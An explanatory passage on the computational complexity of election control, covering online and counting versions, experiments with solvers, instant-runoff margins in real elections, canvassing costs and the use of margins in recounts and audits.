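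Hemaspaandra and colleagues constructed a rule for which online control is PSPACE-complete, even with two candidates. One candidate's name encodes a logical formula, and the voters arrive in groups of three. When deleting voters, the chair must delete exactly one of the first two in each group, and this choice sets one variable to true or false. The third voter's ballot sets the next variable. All candidates win if the resulting formula is true, and otherwise none do. The chair and the voters therefore take turns setting variables, and deciding whether the chair can force the formula to be true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The rule is too artificial for real elections, and the 2012 work left open whether online control is PSPACE-complete under any natural rule.

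### Why a fixed limit helps

If the number of additions or deletions is capped at a fixed constant, online control drops to coNP, because "no" answers then have proofs that can be checked quickly. Suppose 100 voters remain and the dean can delete at most two ballots. She can delete none, one of 100 ballots, or one of 4,950 pairs, for a total of 5,051 patterns. To prove that she cannot guarantee success, one can list, for each pattern, votes that make her fail, with each vote depending only on what she has done so far. With no limit, there would be 2^100 patterns. For any fixed limit, the number of patterns is polynomial in the number of voters, although the exponent grows with the limit.

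### The worst case under plurality

Plurality is much simpler because the worst case is obviously that everyone still to come votes for the strongest unacceptable candidate. In *Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections*, the conference version of the same work, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe use this to show that the constructive and destructive versions of adding and deleting voters are all in P.

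When adding voters, the candidate going door to door registers every supporter she meets until she reaches the limit on how many she can add. She can decline to register any voter who opposes her, so only the registered voters she has yet to meet can add to a rival's total. If she has 40 votes, her strongest rival has 34 and six registered voters remain, she is sure of at least a tie.

The dean has to be more careful, and her best policy is to pocket a ballot only if it supports a candidate who currently has the most votes among those she wants to stop. Suppose she wants p to win, p has 12 votes, a has 9 and b has 7, and she can pocket two more ballots. The current voter supports b, and five others have yet to vote. If she lets this ballot through and the next five all support a, she can pocket two of them, and a ties p at 12. If she pockets the ballot for b, she can pocket only one of the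 five, and a wins with 13.

This model assumes an extremely pessimistic chair. If many people have yet to vote, they could all vote against the chair's wishes, so under most ordinary rules the chair cannot guarantee success. A campaign with a reasonable forecast would instead want to know its chance of winning.

### Counting the groups that elect p

Suppose the chair knows every ballot but not which absent voters will turn up. If every group of absent voters is equally likely to appear, candidate p's chance of winning is the fraction of groups whose arrival makes p win. Wojtas, Magiera and colleagues (2018), in *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections*, therefore studied a counting version of control. They asked how many sets of at most k added voters make p the only winner, rather than whether any such set exists.

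Take a plurality election with these votes:

| Candidate | Registered supporters | Absent supporters |
|---|---|---|
| p | 5 | 3 |
| a | 5 | 2 |
| b | 4 | 2 |

The seven absent voters can form 128 groups. To win alone, p has to gain more votes than a and at least as many as b:

- If none of p's absent supporters vote, p cannot win alone.
- If one votes, none of a's and at most one of b's may vote. There are 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 such groups.
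- If two vote, at most one of a's may vote, and any of b's. There are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 such groups.
- If all three vote, p wins whatever the others do. There are 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 such groups.

In total, 61 of the 128 groups make p the only winner, so p's chance is about 48%.

Groups of different sizes need not be equally likely. Let P(i) be the probability that exactly i absent voters turn up, and Q(i) the share of groups of that size that elect p. Then p's chance of winning is

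P(0)Q(0) + P(1)Q(1) + … + P(n)Q(n),

where n is the number of absent voters. In the example, 19 of the 35 groups of four elect p, so p's chance is about 54% if exactly four people turn up. The formula also covers absent voters who each decide independently with the same probability, but not voters with different probabilities.

In a larger plurality election, the chair fixes the number of p's absent supporters who vote and then considers the rivals one at a time. A table records how many groups of each size keep p ahead of every rival considered so far. This takes polynomial time, and so does counting the successful plans for the other three voter problems.

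Wojtas and colleagues found that under 2-approval, it is hard to count the groups of absent voters whose addition would elect p, even though finding one is easy. In their proof, each absent voter approves of two of p's rivals and is represented by a line joining them. Adding a group elects p exactly when no two of its lines share an endpoint. Matching algorithms can quickly find one such group of a given size, but counting them all is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. Counting is also #P-hard under k-approval for every larger fixed k, and under approval, Condorcet and maximin.

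With single-peaked preferences, counting becomes easy again for k-approval with any fixed k, for Condorcet, and for every rule that elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever there are any. Wojtas and colleagues could not settle approval voting, because the greedy method finds one plan but does not count the others.

Counting the groups of voters that achieve the chair's goal is equally hard for constructive and destructive control, because each permitted group either makes p the only winner or does not, so subtracting one count from the total gives the other. Under approval voting, the chair can quickly find one way to stop p from winning alone, but it cannot quickly count all the ways unless every #P problem can be solved quickly.

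A campaign that doesn't need an exact count can estimate p's chance of winning by drawing random groups of absent voters and recording how often p wins. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is at most half a percentage point.

### Voters who respond to the chair

*Control in the presence of manipulators* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2020) covers elections in which some voters, called manipulators, have not yet filled in their ballots and may vote strategically. They may work with the chair or against the chair. If they oppose the chair, the result can depend on who acts first.

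Suppose p, a, b and c have four points each under 2-approval, and one registered manipulator has yet to vote. Three absent voters each approve of p and a different rival, and the chair may add one of them. If the chair moves first, the added voter brings p and one rival to five points, and the manipulator then approves of that rival, who wins with six. If the manipulator moves first and approves of a and b, the chair adds the voter for p and c, and all four candidates tie on five points. The manipulator can approve of only two of the three rivals, so the chair can always add a voter who approves of p and a rival the manipulator left out.

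When the chair moves first, it needs a single plan that works against every set of hostile ballots, so the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ for any rule whose winners are quick to compute. When the manipulators move first, the chair can use a different plan for each set of hostile ballots. This puts the problem in Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems that are in Σ₂ᵖ once their "yes" and "no" answers are swapped. Fitzsimmons and colleagues constructed voting rules for which these problems are as hard as any in their classes.

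Deleting voters is easier when the chair moves first, because the chair can delete the manipulators, and deleting a manipulator is always at least as good as deleting someone else. If the manipulators outnumber its deletions, the chair uses every deletion on them and only has to check whether those who remain can defeat it, which is in coNP. Otherwise, it deletes all the manipulators and faces an ordinary control problem, which is in NP. If the manipulators are on the chair's side, the problem is in NP, because a list of voters to add or delete and a set of ballots for the allies prove that the plan works.

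For plurality, approval and Condorcet, Fitzsimmons and colleagues proved that every voter problem that is in P without manipulators stays in P with them, whether the manipulators help or oppose the chair and whoever moves first. Manipulators who oppose the chair have an obvious best ballot. If the chair wants to stop c, they approve only of c under approval voting and rank c first under Condorcet. If the chair wants p to win under plurality, they all vote for p's strongest rival. The chair can fill in these ballots in advance and use the ordinary methods. Under Borda, a hostile voter who ranks p last must still decide how to divide the other points among p's rivals, and Fitzsimmons and colleagues found a case in which competition with manipulators makes the problem harder unless NP equals coNP.

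## Does computational hardness protect real elections?

The argument that hardness protects elections is that a chair must work out which voters to add or delete, and has no plan to carry out if that calculation isn't finished before polling day. Yang traces much of the research on control to the belief that complexity is a robust barrier against strategic behaviour.

The argument that computational hardness protects real elections has several gaps. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, which may not resemble any real election. The proofs need the number of candidates to grow, and with five candidates an integer program usually finds the smallest set of voters to add or delete. A chair may also accept a larger set than necessary, which a greedy method finds quickly under approval voting. Plurality, the most widely used rule, lacks this protection. For the other rules, the protection depends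 on how often a chair would face an election that is hard in practice.

### Random elections with a ten-minute limit

In *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, Rothe and Schend (2012) ran the first experiments on NP-hard control problems. They set the number of candidates and the number of voters each to 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128, and generated 500 elections for each of the 36 combinations. In one set of tests, every ballot was equally likely. The other modelled a society with two main camps, where on average a third of the voters all cast one randomly chosen ballot, another third all cast a second randomly chosen ballot, and the rest voted at random. The chair could add or delete a number of voters equal to at most a third of the registered electorate, and chose any added voters from a pool as large as that electorate.

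Their program first ran quick tests for hopeless cases. For example, some rival may have so much support near the top of the ballots that the rival would reach a majority before p even if every deletion hurt the rival and none hurt p. If the tests settled nothing, the program sorted the voters by how much they helped p and tried sets of deletions, beginning with the least helpful voters. It stopped when it found a plan, ran out of sets or reached ten minutes. The results for deleting voters, over all 36 sizes, were:

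| Rule and electorate | Plan found | No plan exists | Time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucklin, random ballots | 50% | 38% | 11% |
| Bucklin, two camps | 14% | 79% | 7% |
| Fallback, random ballots | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Fallback, two camps | 14% | 74% | 12% |

In the tests of adding voters, the program ran out of time in 6% to 13% of elections. Rothe and Schend did not test adding or deleting voters under plurality, because those problems are in P. Their plurality experiments cover other kinds of control, such as splitting the voters into two groups.

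Larger elections were sometimes easier. Under Bucklin with random ballots and 128 candidates, the program ran out of time on 263 of the 500 elections with 32 voters. With 128 voters, it ran out of time on only 83 of 500 and found a plan in the other 417. There are more than 10^34 ways to delete up to 42 of 128 voters, so one of the first sets the program tried must have worked. In the two-camp elections of the same size, it proved that no plan existed in 443 cases, which only the quick tests could have done in ten minutes.

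Most of these elections were therefore easy because the chair either had more than enough budget or could not succeed at all. A budget of a third of the electorate is far beyond any real campaign. The hardest cases are likely to be those in which the budget is close to the fewest voters the chair must add or delete to succeed, and few such cases arise when the budget is fixed and generous. Rothe and Schend point out that random ballots also help the chair because they leave all the candidates about equally popular.

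### Real ballots and an ordinary solver

Polyakovskiy, Berghammer and Neumann (2014), in *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming*, looked for the smallest set of voters to delete, so they didn't have to choose a limit on the number of deletions. They took their elections from PrefLib, an online library of real preference data, and used the commercial solver CPLEX on a desktop computer.

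For Condorcet, the program has one variable per voter, equal to 1 if the voter stays and 0 if the chair deletes them. The solver keeps as many voters as possible while p beats every rival by at least one vote. Solvers of this kind use a method called branch and bound. They first allow fractions, as if the chair could keep 0.4 of a voter. That version is easy to solve, and its solution gives an upper limit on how many voters any real plan can keep. The solver then picks a voter, splits the problem into one branch that keeps that voter and one that deletes them, and calculates a new limit for each. It drops any branch whose limit is no better than the best plan found so far.

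| Rule | Smallest plan found | No plan exists | Longest time for one election | Time for all elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 605 | 22 | 0.08 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Maximin | 605 | 22 | 28 seconds | 117 seconds |
| Bucklin (simplified) | 605 | 22 | 93 seconds | 430 seconds |
| Range voting | 293 | 38 | 3.5 seconds | 25 seconds |

The solver solved every case, including a range-voting election with 299,664 voters and five candidates. Polyakovskiy and colleagues conclude that a hardness proof does not reliably protect against this kind of fraud.

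However, few of these elections had both many candidates and many voters. Of the 627 used for the first three rules, 523 had fewer than ten candidates, and half of those had no more than 21 voters. Most elections with 100 or more candidates had only four or five voters. The earlier results on few candidates and few voters already suggested that such elections would be manageable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the inputs that make the problems NP-hard. It provides good evidence about ordinary public elections, most of which have few candidates, although the collection also includes skating championships, ski races and web searches.

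The results also depend on being able to find the winner quickly. Under Kemeny's rule, where this is hard, the solver that Fitzsimmons and colleagues used finished only about half of its elections.

### How many ballots would have changed a real result?

Even a chair with a perfect solver needs enough voters to add or delete. Under plurality, the number needed to stop the winner is a subtraction. Under instant-runoff voting it can be much smaller than the final count suggests. Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, use an election with 86 voters:

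| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | a, c, b, d |
| 21 | b, c, a, d |
| 20 | c first, a second |
| 5 | d, b, c, a |

The rule eliminates d, whose voters move to b, and then c, whose voters move to a. Candidate a then beats b by 60 votes to 26, a lead of 34. But c was eliminated with 20 votes to b's 26. If the chair adds six voters who rank c first, b and c tie. If b loses the tie-break, all of b's votes move to c, who beats a by 52 to 40.

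To find such plans, Blom and colleagues apply branch and bound to the order in which candidates go out. In the example, the search starts with the known plan of adding 34 voters. For d to win, a has to go out before d. Candidate a has 40 first places and only five voters prefer d to a, so this would take at least 35 added voters, and the search can discard all six orders in which d wins. By the same reasoning, any order in which b wins needs at least 14. No such limit rules out c, so the search first tries the orders in which c wins. It finds the plan with six voters and then discards the orders in which b wins, because they need more.

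Blom and colleagues calculated how many ballots someone would have had to add to change the winner in 28 American local elections, including these:

| Election | Candidates | Ballots cast | Lead in the final round | Ballots to add | Share of ballots cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County assessor, 2008 | 7 | 312,771 | 7,299 | 2,221 | 0.7% |
| San Leandro mayor, 2010 | 7 | 23,494 | 232 | 232 | 1.0% |
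| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 11 | 122,268 | 2,025 | 2,025 | 1.7% |
| Aspen city council, 2009 | 11 | 2,544 | 323 | 70 | 2.8% |
| Minneapolis mayor, 2013 | 36 | 79,415 | 13,898 | 13,898 | 17.5% |
| San Francisco mayor, 2007 | 18 | 149,465 | 101,674 | 101,674 | 68.0% |

Deleting ballots instead of adding them would have taken the same number in 26 of the 28 elections and slightly fewer in the other two. These counts are the minimum needed for destructive control. They assume that ties break in the chair's favor and, for additions, that there are absent voters with the right rankings.

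Computing exact instant-runoff margins is NP-hard, yet the program took no more than six seconds on any election tested. The Minneapolis candidates could have been eliminated in about 10^41 different orders, but the program had to solve only two linear programs to find the smallest number of added voters that would change the result.

The margins were a more reliable obstacle. In the median election, changing the winner would have taken extra ballots equal to about 18% of those cast. But in six of the 28 elections, it would have taken less than 3%.

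A parliamentary majority can be easier to overturn than the overall vote suggests, because a chair can concentrate on the closest seats. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) examines the 2015 election in New South Wales, where the Liberal–National coalition won 46% of first preferences against 34% for the Labor parties. The coalition took 54 of the 93 seats and would have lost its majority by losing eight of them. Changing 10,398 of the 4.56 million ballots cast would have been enough, if the changes were made in its eight closest seats. In one of these, Lismore, changing 209 ballots would have changed the winner, although the final-round count suggested it would take 1,173.

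These figures are for changed ballots. Deleting one ballot and adding a different one has the same effect as changing it, so a chair able to do both would have needed at most 20,796 additions and deletions in total, or about 0.5% of the votes cast. Choosing the seats is computationally easy once the margins are known, because the chair only has to sort the seats by margin.

In *The Impact of a Coalition*, Xia (2022) proves tight bounds on the likelihood that a group of a given size could change the result of a large election through manipulation, bribery or various kinds of voter control. The bounds cover many voting rules and do not assume that every ranking is equally likely. They describe how often such an opportunity exists, but not how difficult it is to recognise one, which is what NP-hardness concerns.

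### From ballots to front doors

In the model, everyone the chair adds turns up and votes as expected. In a real campaign, many of the people canvassers visit would have voted anyway or will stay at home regardless.

Measuring the effect of a visit to a voter requires an experiment. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization*, an overview of this research, describes the American campaign of 1924, when the League of Women Voters canvassed door to door and two million Boy Scouts reminded citizens to vote. The political scientist Gosnell admitted that nobody knew what difference the campaign had made, since turnout may have changed for other reasons. In randomised experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random whom to contact and comparing those people's turnout with everyone else's.

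Door-to-door canvassing can raise turnout by 7 to 10 percentage points among the people targeted, according to Wikisum's *Arceneaux and Nickerson*, a set of student notes on a 2009 re-analysis of 11 field experiments. The notes warn readers not to rely on them, and the effect may not carry over to other elections. In *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, Mann and Haenschen reject the common view that mobilisation is "settled science", because researchers have paid too little attention to how prominent each election was. Pooled estimates are substantially smaller in Europe than in the United States, and two Danish experiments found no effect.

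At 7 to 10 points, a campaign has to target between 10 and 14 people for each extra voter. It also has to guess whom they support. If a share q of the extra voters prefer the campaign's candidate and the rest prefer the opponent, each extra voter is worth 2q − 1 votes on average. With e for the effect of a visit on turnout and L for the opponent's lead, the number of visits needed to draw level is about

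L ÷ (e × (2q − 1)).

San Leandro's mayoral election, with a lead of 232, gives a small example. Suppose each visit costs $5, an assumed price:

| Extra voters who support the runner-up | Extra voters needed | Visits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 232 | 2,320 to 3,314 | $11,600 to $16,600 |
| 80% | 387 | 3,867 to 5,524 | $19,300 to $27,600 |
| 60% | 1,160 | 11,600 to 16,571 | $58,000 to $82,900 |

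When only 60% of the extra voters support the runner-up, the campaign may need to visit a number of people equal to 70% of the election's turnout. At 50%, no number of visits is enough on average. An algorithm therefore can't make up for a campaign's inability to predict voters' preferences.

These figures are also averages, so a campaign that makes the calculated number of visits has only about an even chance of closing the gap. In the case that needs the fewest visits, if visits work independently, about 320 more would raise that chance to roughly 98%.

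The model of Barr and colleagues, in which each voter has their own price, comes closer to this situation. A campaign could divide the price of a visit by the net votes it expects to gain. Suppose a visit raises turnout by 8 points everywhere. In one neighbourhood, 70% of residents support the candidate and a visit costs $4. In another, 90% do, but a visit costs $10 because the homes are far apart. The campaign pays $125 per net vote in the first and about $156 in the second, so it should start with the first. With two main candidates, sorting solves the problem, as it does in the destructive problems, and here the campaign sorts by price per net vote.

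Campaigns can sometimes manage without predicting how each person will vote. In 1998 a well-organised campaign in Kansas used personal contact to bring hundreds of churchgoers to Republican primaries. The state's Board of Education then had a six-to-four conservative majority, which made a major change in policy the following year. Churchgoing was a good enough guide to how these people would vote, and turnout was so low that a few hundred of them could matter.

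### What hardness results are still good for

Yang accepts that experiments have weakened the case for complexity as a barrier, but defends the theory as a necessary first step towards understanding the problems. For a first comparison of voting rules, a complexity result is more informative when it shows that control is easy. If a control problem is in P, a chair who knows the votes never faces a serious computational obstacle, whereas an NP-hard problem may be difficult only in elections that don't occur in practice.

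The filter is more useful with a finer classification of resistance. Bui and colleagues argue that anyone who treats resistance as protection should also show that approximation algorithms do not undermine it. Condorcet and approval voting are both resistant in the original sense, but only Condorcet fully passes this test for adding and deleting voters. Approval voting passes it in part. Another test is whether a rule stays resistant when the electorate is single-peaked, and neither rule does.

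Hardness may matter more in large automated votes. Software agents could vote on thousands of web pages or products, so there might be many candidates and voters, and an attacker might have only seconds to act. The PrefLib experiments barely cover this kind of election. Even in such votes, hardness would protect the result only if most of the elections an attacker faces were hard, and an NP-hardness proof guarantees only that some are. Blom and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Conitzer and Sandholm that no voting rule can make manipulation usually hard. That result concerns voters who misreport their preferences, so it does not show whether control can be made usually hard.

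The algorithms also have legitimate uses. A party that drives its supporters to the polls faces the problem of adding voters, and a fast method helps it to spend its money well. Election officials can use the same calculations to check whether a known fault could have changed a result:

- **Lost ballots:** If fewer ballots are missing than someone would have to add to change the winner, the result stands whatever the missing ballots contained.
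- **Double voting:** Australian officials investigated almost 19,000 cases after the 2013 federal election. In such cases they may know how many ballots are false but not which ones. The result is safe if that number is smaller than the number of deletions needed to change it.
- **Recounts:** Many places order a recount when the final round is close. In the Sydney seat of Balmain in 2011, the Greens won that round by 2,477 votes, but in an earlier round they had avoided elimination by only 775. A recount rule based on the final round would miss this.

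Assuming the worst case is sensible, even though a real chair is unlikely to know every ballot. An official who wants to be certain of a result has to allow for the most damaging set of lost or false ballots.

In 2013 a recount for Western Australia's six Senate seats found that 1,375 ballots had gone missing, and the state had to vote again in 2014. Blom and colleagues suggest that knowing the margin might have avoided the second vote. The Senate uses the multi-seat form of the single transferable vote, for which their method gives only an upper limit on the margin. *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (2025) addresses the lower limit, which officials need to declare a result safe.

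Margins also determine how much checking an election needs. In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the announced result. They keep sampling until the evidence supports that result strongly enough or they have to count every ballot by hand. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong result has at most a 5% chance of passing the audit. The smaller the margin, the more ballots officials have to examine, so an overstated margin could lead them to stop too soon.

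### Law, secrecy and detection

The model does not distinguish lawful acts from unlawful ones. It could represent penalties as higher prices for unlawful acts. A plan might then exceed the chair's budget even under plurality, where the computation is easy.

The model assumes that a chair knows individual votes. The secret ballot hides them, so a chair cannot know exactly whose absence would help. However, party membership, past turnout and the results of each polling station can all reveal something about how people are likely to vote. The complete sets of anonymous ballots that Blom and colleagues need for their calculations could also show a future chair which combinations of preferences are common in a district.

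Detecting interference is a separate problem from computing how to interfere. Polyakovskiy and colleagues assume that the chair tries to hide the interference by changing as little as possible, so better algorithms may make fraud harder to notice. An audit of paper ballots can reveal a miscount, but someone who was kept away from the polls leaves no ballot to examine. Detecting that kind of deletion takes other evidence, such as voter complaints, records of who was removed from the register, and unexplained falls in turnout.
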